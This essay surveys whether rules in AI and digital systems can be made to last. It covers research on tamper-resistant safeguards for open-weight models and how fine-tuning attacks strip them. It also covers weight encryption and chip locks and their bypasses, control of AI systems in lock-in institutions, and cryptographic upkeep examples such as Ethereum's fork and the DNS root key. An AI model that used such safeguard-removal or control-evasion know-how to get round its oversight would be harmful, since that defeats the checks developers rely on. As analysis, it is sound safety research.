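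Independent tests did not reproduce the biosecurity result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks on the released model, changing only the random numbers used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An adversary could therefore break the defence by trying the same attack a few more times.

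Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over attacks. The version they examined was claimed to resist 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations on one approach. An adversary can try every attack and keep the best result, so the average understates the danger.

TAR must have hidden the forbidden knowledge instead of removing it. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% in the standard test but over 45%, without any further training, when the researchers put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. The later version recovered much of its score after training on text that did not contain the forbidden knowledge and so can't have taught it the answers.

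### Newer defences and longer attacks

Researchers have since proposed many other defences. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen, most of them published since 2025. Some try to stop harmful training from working. Others let it work but try to make the model lose its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a harmful but useless model.

All of these defences assume a limited attacker. In one common design, the developer chooses weights θ so that the model stays safe at θ + δ for every change δ in some set Δ, such as all changes up to a certain size. Suppose Δ covers changes up to size 100 and each training step can move the weights by 1. An attacker who keeps moving in the same direction leaves the protected region after 100 steps, and the developer can't stop this because the weights are already public.

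Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences by letting the attacker train for longer. They used four models with seven or eight billion weights and three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through 9,000 harmful examples three times. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest speed, all six defended versions finally scored within 0.013 of the undefended version.

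Some defences partly worked. One, called VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on one of the four models. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is roughly what the self-destructing designs are meant to achieve.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had built-in defences. For each pairing of attack and model, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker.

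Every model's worst score was above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the model it was built on, but its general-knowledge score had dropped from 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences from scratch on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without ruining the model. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial, where Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with eight billion.

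Some defences worked against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that might accidentally damage the safeguards while adapting a model for its own business. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences all scored at least 0.82.

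An operator may be able to bypass a model's constraints without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to training is an incomplete test, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal values with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that safeguards remain vulnerable to such methods if they suppress a behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in place. It proposes a defence that includes one of these methods in training, and this made attacks using either that method or further training less successful.

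### Leaving the knowledge out

If hidden knowledge is so easy to recover, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. A program first flagged documents containing suspicious keywords. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

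The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the standard biosecurity test. On a harder version, in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

They then trained the filtered models on biosecurity texts for 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best models protected by other methods. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the main rival method's protection. This is much better evidence of resistance than TAR produced. The filtered models are harder to retrain because the attacker has to teach them something new, and can't just uncover knowledge they already contain.

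The attacker can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both supplied the passage and trained the model further. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model, since they could read the passage themselves.

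Filtering also suits only some rules. A toxin recipe depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. But a rule such as "never help anyone seize power" or "stop when the court orders it" concerns what the model is willing to do, and that willingness doesn't come from any particular set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to retrain, and they suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for dispositions. Many rules that someone might want to make permanent concern dispositions.

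### Weights that need a key or a chip

A developer can encrypt the weight file and give the key only to approved customers. A thief without the key can't use the file, but a customer's machine has to decrypt it before running the model. Unless special hardware hides the machine's memory from the customer, they can save the decrypted weights, train the model to stop refusing requests, and pass the result on.

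In January 2024, a commercial model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said the copy carried a watermark, but a watermark can at most help show where a copy came from.

Decryption takes little time. A modern processor core can decrypt several gigabytes per second, so a 16-gigabyte file, enough for a model with eight billion weights, takes a few seconds. Keeping the weights hidden while the model runs can cause a longer delay. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that putting a whole model inside the protected area of an ordinary processor can make it up to 50 times slower. AI chips with built-in protection have greatly reduced this slowdown. In tests the same year, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most language-model queries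 by less than 7%.

A slowdown that small is no longer a serious objection, but the protection has often failed. In 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined phone apps that contained AI models. 41% of the apps did not protect their models at all, and the researchers extracted the models from 66% of the others with simple tools that watched the app while it ran. To avoid the fiftyfold slowdown, some designers had protected only the most sensitive part of a model and run the rest on an ordinary graphics chip. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers could still steal models protected in this way. Nvidia's protected mode depends on the chip proving what it is running, but the TEE.fail researchers got past this check with an attestation from another machine.

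A developer can also scramble the weights so that only a particular chip gives correct results. Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues published a design of this kind in 2020. In a common type of neural network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Suppose a unit should pass on 4. The developer trains and publishes weights that make the total −4, and a secret bit in the chip makes it reverse the sign for that unit. The chip then passes on 4, while an ordinary computer passes on 0. In tests on image-recognition networks, these errors reduced accuracy by 73% to 80% when the model ran without the right chip.

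Reversing a sign takes almost no extra time, so this method is much faster than running the whole model in a protected area. But the published weights still contain much of what the model learned, and an adversary with suitable data can try to repair them by further training. The designers reported that their networks resisted this as well. Their evidence came from a test against limited attackers, as did the evidence for TAR before others tried to break it.

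The model works fully for the chip's legitimate owner, including for any harmful purpose that no other safeguard blocks. To constrain the owner, the chip must also refuse to run the model without its rule, and the rule then lasts only as long as the chip withstands the owner's attacks. Obfuscating the whole model would remove the need for a chip, if anyone could make obfuscation fast enough.

### What a test of a few hours can show

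The longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, less than 1/50,000 of a century. Renting the processors for that long would cost about $100, at around $3 per hour each. The attack used 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. They think good training data could be a bigger obstacle, since the relatively harmless biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity material used in such experiments cost over $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material might be much harder to put together. The difficulty of getting data is a good reason to expect filtering to deter amateurs and small groups, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop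 a government. A patient adversary could also collect the material slowly over decades.

Qi and colleagues compare these evaluations to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police within ten minutes, but of little use for a safe that will be left unguarded for a century. A fixed training budget is like the 15-minute limit, except that someone attacking an AI model can practise on as many copies as they like without setting off an alarm.

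Zloczower and colleagues recommend tracking how harmfulness changes throughout the attack instead of reporting a score at one stopping point. If harmfulness is still rising at the end, the defence is probably about to fail. A flat curve is encouraging, but it shows only that this attack had stopped making progress. Someone may later find a different attack, and AI systems are increasingly able to search for one. The software in *TamperBench* already chooses attack settings automatically.

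A high attack cost also does less to make a rule permanent than to limit everyday misuse. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000, most people who download the model will never do it, but the first person who does can publish an unprotected copy that everyone else can get for free. To keep the rule in force everywhere, the defence would have to stop every adversary who ever tried.

### The cost of training an equivalent model

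Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that their adversary would not use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into training the original model, because at that point the adversary could train a model without safeguards. An adversary who only wants the model's abilities will either remove the rule or train an equivalent model without it, whichever is cheaper. Even if the rule were impossible to remove, avoiding it would therefore cost no more than training an equivalent model.

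R has been falling quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that training GPT-2, OpenAI's leading language model in 2019, cost about $43,000. In early 2026 he trained a model that matched GPT-2 on a group of standard tests for about $73, in three hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If this continued for ten years, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $3,000, even if chips got no cheaper. The trend may well slow, but it would have to stop very soon for the cost of retraining to protect a rule for centuries.

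An adversary may not have to pay for training. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so the adversary could perhaps just wait for a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Governments could try to keep R high by controlling AI chips or training data, but they would have to police every large computer for as long as the rule is meant to last, which is a much bigger job than locking one file.

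If the adversary needs one particular system, a lock on it could matter long after equivalent models have become cheap to train. Nobody can recreate a specific digital person by training a new model on public text. Similarly, if an AI controls a bank account with a secret signing key, a new model with the same abilities wouldn't have the key. But the lock would have to withstand attacks for the whole time.

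## Systems that last because someone maintains them

A cryptographic scheme that nobody maintains has to withstand every attack invented during the rule's intended lifetime. If someone replaces the scheme every few years, each one only has to hold until the next is in place. Maintenance might therefore preserve a rule for centuries even if no single scheme would.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most ambitious case that maintenance can make a system last. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, an institution could preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

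### How an AI-run institution could preserve its values

Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The institution stores its values as digital minds, either emulated people or purpose-built AI systems. Unlike a written rule, a mind can judge cases that nobody foresaw.
2. Error correction repairs small faults in the stored data before they accumulate.
3. Copies in many distant places survive any local disaster. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.
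4. AI systems loyal to the institution do all the work it depends on, including repairs and defence, so it doesn't need the cooperation of people who might rebel.
5. If the institution starts out with uncontested military and economic power, it can watch anyone who might become a threat.

Loyalty is the hardest part, because an AI system has to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it does. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a stored copy in its original state whenever an important decision comes up, and telling it only what it needs to know. Rewinding, which lets an adversary defeat a three-attempt limit, would help the defender here. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts, and copies that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot. If some topic kept causing disagreement, the institution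 could avoid it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about a dominant institution's power solid, and the argument about loyalty somewhat less certain. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. It wouldn't have to be perfectly stable at first, because its founders could invest enough to keep it stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it last for centuries.

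### Nine copies and a majority vote

Suppose the institution keeps nine copies of its rule file. Every day it compares them and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks. The majority is lost only if at least five copies go bad on the same day. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance is about

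126 × (1/1,000)^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-13,

or one in 8 trillion. Over a million years of daily checks, the total risk is still only about 1 in 22,000. A single copy would last less than three years on average.

Voting works for computation too. The machines can perform each part of a calculation several times and use the most common result in the next part. Finnveden and colleagues cite a result that goes back to John von Neumann, which shows that a calculation of w steps needs only about w log w steps with this protection. Guarding against random faults therefore takes little extra computation.

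However, multiplying the five probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer and damaging all its bits at once. Suppose a single cause, such as a software flaw shared by all nine machines, also has a one-in-a-million chance each day of corrupting every copy. The daily risk then rises by a factor of about 8 million, and the institution can expect to lose its file within about 2,700 years.

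An adversary has no reason to attack the copies independently. They could use the same flaw on all nine machines or tamper with the program that compares the files. They could also get an altered file accepted as an official update, and the system would then copy it to every site and overwrite any surviving original as an error.

Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts the argument about error correction and proposes deliberately attacking the error correction itself. One idea is to end an unwanted lock-in by adding random noise to the weights of the AI system in control. An attacker would need enough access to the system to do this, and Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether outsiders could do catastrophic damage. Using different hardware, software and staff at each site would help protect the system, but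 all nine sites would still need to accept the same updates.

### Renewing a signature before it fails

People already use upkeep to keep old signatures trustworthy. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, set out an internet standard for documents that archives must keep for 30 years or more. It relies on timestamping services, which sign a file's hash together with the current date. For a rule file, it could work like this:

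1. In 2026 the developer signs the file with an elliptic-curve key, and a timestamping service confirms that the file and signature existed on that date.
2. In 2032, while elliptic-curve signatures are still secure, the archive obtains a second timestamp that covers the first. The new one uses a hash-based signature.
3. In 2040 someone builds a quantum computer that can forge elliptic-curve signatures. They can now put a perfect 2026 signature on a laxer file, but they can't produce a 2032 timestamp for it.
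4. Before anyone breaks the hash-based scheme, the archive adds another timestamp, and so on.

Someone checking the file in 2300 would need the newest timestamp to be secure then. Each older timestamp need only have been secure when the next was added. If the hash function weakens, the archive has to rehash the files with a new function, because a forger might otherwise substitute a different file that has the same hash under the old one.

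The work involved is small because one timestamp can cover thousands of files if the archive combines their hashes in a tree. In *ELSA*, Geihs and Buchmann (2018) tested a storage system in a scenario with 12,000 files and 100 years of upkeep. Renewing the timestamps on all the files took 0.34 seconds, compared with about 22 minutes for the best earlier system. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, includes functions for both kinds of renewal, according to its documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

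Renewal has to happen before the old method fails, and people may not know in time that it is about to. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two separate records that use different hash functions and timestamping services with different signature schemes. If one scheme fails, it could discredit many services at once. A long lapse, such as during a war, could also break the chain permanently. An unbroken chain shows which rule file is the old one, but it doesn't make any machine apply those rules.

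### Refreshing a shared secret

No later upkeep can protect an encrypted file that an adversary has already copied. Geihs and Buchmann instead store secret data using secret sharing, which doesn't depend on any computational assumption. It divides a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine the line and hence the secret. One point fits a line through any possible secret. (Real schemes use remainders after division by a prime, so that even the size of a share reveals nothing.)

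An adversary might break into one holder's safe and then, years later, another's. The holders can guard against this by refreshing their shares. They add a random line that passes through zero, say y = 5x, so the shares become 15, 23 and 31. The new line is y = 7 + 8x, and the secret is still 7. An adversary who combines the first holder's old share, 10, with the second holder's new one, 23, gets the wrong answer, −3. In practice each holder contributes part of the random line, so nobody has to know the secret to refresh the shares. *PROPYLA* (2017), another design for long-term storage, has the holders refresh their shares at regular intervals.

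The adversary now has to rob enough holders between two refreshes, much as they would have to corrupt five of the nine copies between two checks. The holders have to delete their old shares after each refresh and need an equally secure way to exchange the refresh data. Mathematics cannot prevent a large enough group of holders from meeting and recovering the secret whenever they like.

### How much replacement helps

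Suppose a signature scheme has a 0.5% chance of being broken in any year. The chance that it survives 1,000 years is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. Now suppose a rule depends on three such schemes, an adversary has to break all of them to forge a change, and maintainers replace all three every ten years. Each scheme has a 4.9% chance of failing within its decade, so the chance that all three fail in the same decade is 0.049³, or about 1 in 8,600. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 decades is about 1.2%.

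| Protection | Chance of failure within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| One scheme, replaced every ten years or never | 99.3% |
| Three schemes, never replaced | 98.0% |
| Three schemes, all replaced every ten years | 1.2% |

Combining schemes and replacing them each achieve little alone. Replacing a single scheme doesn't help because the new one is as likely to fail next year as the old one was, and one failure lets the adversary in. If a system combines three schemes, the maintainers can replace a broken one while the others are still secure.

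The 0.5% is made up, and the calculation assumes that the schemes fail independently, that cryptographers keep inventing new ones as good as the old, and that the maintainers never miss a replacement. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a discovery that breaks all three schemes would by itself add a risk of about 9.5% over the millennium.

The sum applies only to signatures. If an adversary records data while the original three schemes protect it, that data has a 98% chance of being exposed within 1,000 years, whatever the maintainers do later.

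The calculation also assumes that the maintainers are honest. Suppose each replacement carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it to change the rule. After 100 replacements, the risk is again about 9.5%, eight times the risk that all three schemes fail together. If the chance at each replacement is 1 in 100, the risk is 63%.

### Whoever can repair a rule can change it

Replacing a broken signature scheme on every machine requires the update key, and whoever controls that key can also sign software with different rules. A developer who destroys the key to prevent this must again rely on a seal.

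A designer could try to build a chip that accepts repairs but not changes to the rules. Suppose the chip stores the hash of its rule file, and the hash function begins to look weak. The chip already has the file, so it could compute a new hash itself, and nobody would need the authority to specify a different file. But someone would have to supply the code for the new hash function, and that supplier could design it to give a laxer file the same hash as the real one, then swap the files later. The designer can't prevent this by requiring a proof that the function is secure, because nobody knows how to prove that of any hash function.

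Secret sharing can divide the update key among several people, but any group with enough shares to make repairs can still change the rules. With nine holders and a threshold of five, any five can change the rules, and if five lose their shares, nobody can make repairs. A threshold of eight makes a conspiracy much harder, but then losing two shares prevents repairs. With nine holders, the threshold and the number of lost shares that prevents repairs always add up to ten.

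### Ethereum's reversal of a theft

A blockchain has no update key for its basic rules. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same record, and each rejects any new block that breaks the rules in its own software. To change the rules, someone has to persuade the people who run those computers to install different software.

Ethereum's users did this in 2016. The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a program on the Ethereum blockchain, held a large sum of investors' ether, the blockchain's currency. On 17 June, Buterin (2016) reported in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that an attacker was draining the fund. The attacker called the function that let investors split off their share, then called it again before the previous call had finished, and so collected the same ether many times. The blockchain ran the faulty program exactly as written, and the attacker neither forged a signature nor broke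 any of the blockchain's rules.

Getting the money back therefore required an exception to the rules. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide to make one. Developers wrote software containing the exception, and users chose whether to run it. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the exception moved about 12 million ether to a contract that repaid investors. The ether came from the attacker's fund and from a fund where friendly hackers had put ether they had rescued. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, wrote that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who add new blocks, supported the change. Six days later Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the foundation's resources to the altered chain, citing a vote among holders of ether and the choices of companies that built on Ethereum.

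Fortune (2016) points out that blockchains by nature make transactions irreversible. Yet the theft was reversed less than five weeks after it was discovered. The old rule survived because a minority refused the new software and continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who wanted the unaltered record could still have it, but they couldn't make the majority use it.

### Bitcoin's exposed coins

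To spend a bitcoin, its owner signs with a private elliptic-curve key, which a powerful enough quantum computer could derive from the public key using Shor's algorithm. Many owners could move their coins to a safer kind of address if Bitcoin had one, but owners who have died or lost their keys can't. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) reports that about 1.1 million coins associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's vanished creator, are in addresses whose public keys are already visible. At $50,000 each, the price on 4 December 2026, they were worth about $55 billion.

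If nothing changes, whoever first builds a suitable quantum computer can take those coins. If the network stops accepting the old signatures after some deadline, nobody can steal the coins, but owners who miss the deadline lose them. Users have relied on two rules: only a coin's owner can spend it, and a valid signature is always enough to spend it. Once others can forge signatures, no software can keep both rules. Unchanged code would still accept any valid signature, but it would no longer ensure that only the owner can spend a coin, which is the purpose of requiring a signature.

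CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* describes two draft proposals, neither of which has an activation date. BIP-360, from December 2024, would add a new kind of address, and BIP-361, from February 2026, would phase out the old signatures. On 3 December 2026, the day after US agencies warned about new cryptographic discoveries, nine developers promised to draft proposals for a quantum-resistant signature scheme by the end of January 2027. One of the developers expects the scheme to be based on SLH-DSA.

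The developers can't impose any of this. Coin Insider's *Nine Bitcoin Developers Make Post-Quantum Signatures Top Priority, Target January 2027 Proposals* notes that adoption depends on Bitcoin's users. According to The Block's *F2Pool cofounder backs post-quantum bitcoin upgrade as developers target January proposals* (2026), a founder of F2Pool, which mined 17% of the previous month's blocks, would support a well-designed change but doesn't think the threat is imminent. Spreading control this widely makes it hard to abuse but also slows repairs. The Ethereum case suggests that users can act quickly when most of them want the same thing, but many Bitcoin users may never agree to freeze other people's coins.

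### The internet's root key

The internet has a real update key, which a small group has maintained since 2010. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a security extension lets computers check signatures on the answers. Those signatures form a chain that ends at a single root key. Computers that check signatures have the public half of that key built in and reject answers that fail the check.

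ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the secret half of the root key in tamper-resistant modules at two guarded sites in the United States. About four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one site for a ceremony, which ICANN streams online. Seven volunteers are assigned to each site, and at least three must take part to activate a module. The root key then signs the working keys for the next three months. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would soon expire and the checks would fail.

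Most of the trouble so far has been mundane. ICANN delayed its first replacement of the root key by a year, to October 2018, because many computers might not have been ready for the new one. In February 2020 it postponed a key-signing ceremony by a few days because a safe wouldn't open. That April, because of the pandemic, a handful of staff signed nine months' worth of keys at once.

For that replacement, the old key signed the new one, and most computers accepted it automatically after seeing it for 30 days. Whoever controls the current key can therefore choose its successor. Guards, cameras, the number of people involved and public attention help prevent misuse. Network operators could also install a different key by hand if they stopped trusting ICANN. The system has worked well for sixteen years, but its root key is still a 2,048-bit RSA key, which a large quantum computer could break.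 Replacing it with a quantum-resistant key will again depend on these people.

In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, loyal AI systems would do this work. They wouldn't die, retire or take bribes, and they could judge whether a proposed change was a genuine repair. This is the best available answer to the update-key conflict, but the rules would then depend on AI systems whose weights someone could alter. Having many of them vote helps against random drift but much less against an adversary, because an argument or input that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt others like it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the voters different backgrounds, which would make their errors more independent but couldn't guarantee full independence.

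### Would a rigid society lose to its competitors?

An institution can maintain a system only as long as the institution itself survives. Hanson objects that rigidity makes a society less efficient, so it loses to less rigid competitors. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, he applies this to a government that resets its digital population whenever a forbidden change is about to happen. Those people do useful work with skills suited to the machines and organisations of their time, so copies restored from generations ago would have skills suited only to machines and organisations that no longer existed.

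Costs that slow growth even slightly compound over such long periods. If two societies start out equal and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1.9%, the faster one is 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years. If the slower one grows by 1% instead, the faster one is about 19,000 times as large.

A reply in the comments, apparently by Karnofsky, calls the full reset an extreme case. The government could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, so less would be lost. Finnveden and colleagues also expect surveillance to become cheap. They estimated in 2022 that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 per hour to rent, and they expect AI systems eventually to far outnumber people. Assigning an AI system to watch each person would then take only a small share of the economy's output.

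Hanson's objection is strongest against rules that restrict what a whole society can learn or build. It is weak against a rule such as refusing requests for toxin recipes, because that hardly slows anyone down. Renewing the signatures on a rule file also takes almost no work.

Karnofsky's main reply is that competition may end. Whoever first automates scientific research could gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months, and there is no sign of a rival civilisation beyond Earth. Karnofsky also suggests that competition could end if the parties agreed to divide up space, or if defence were easy. Assadi similarly argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop competitive pressure, and that it is hard to see what else could.

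Hanson and Karnofsky disagree less than they first appear to. Hanson accepts that a world government, or a place that takes far fewer resources to defend than to attack, might be able to survive with such rigid rules, and he says this worries him. Karnofsky says only that competition might or might not last. He adds that a free society could choose lock-in at any time, while a locked-in society may never get the chance to reverse it. Even an unlikely lock-in therefore becomes more probable over time.

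A world government would also change the purpose of the cryptography. It would have no outside rivals, so the main threat to the rule would come from the people or AI systems that maintain it, and they would already hold the update key.
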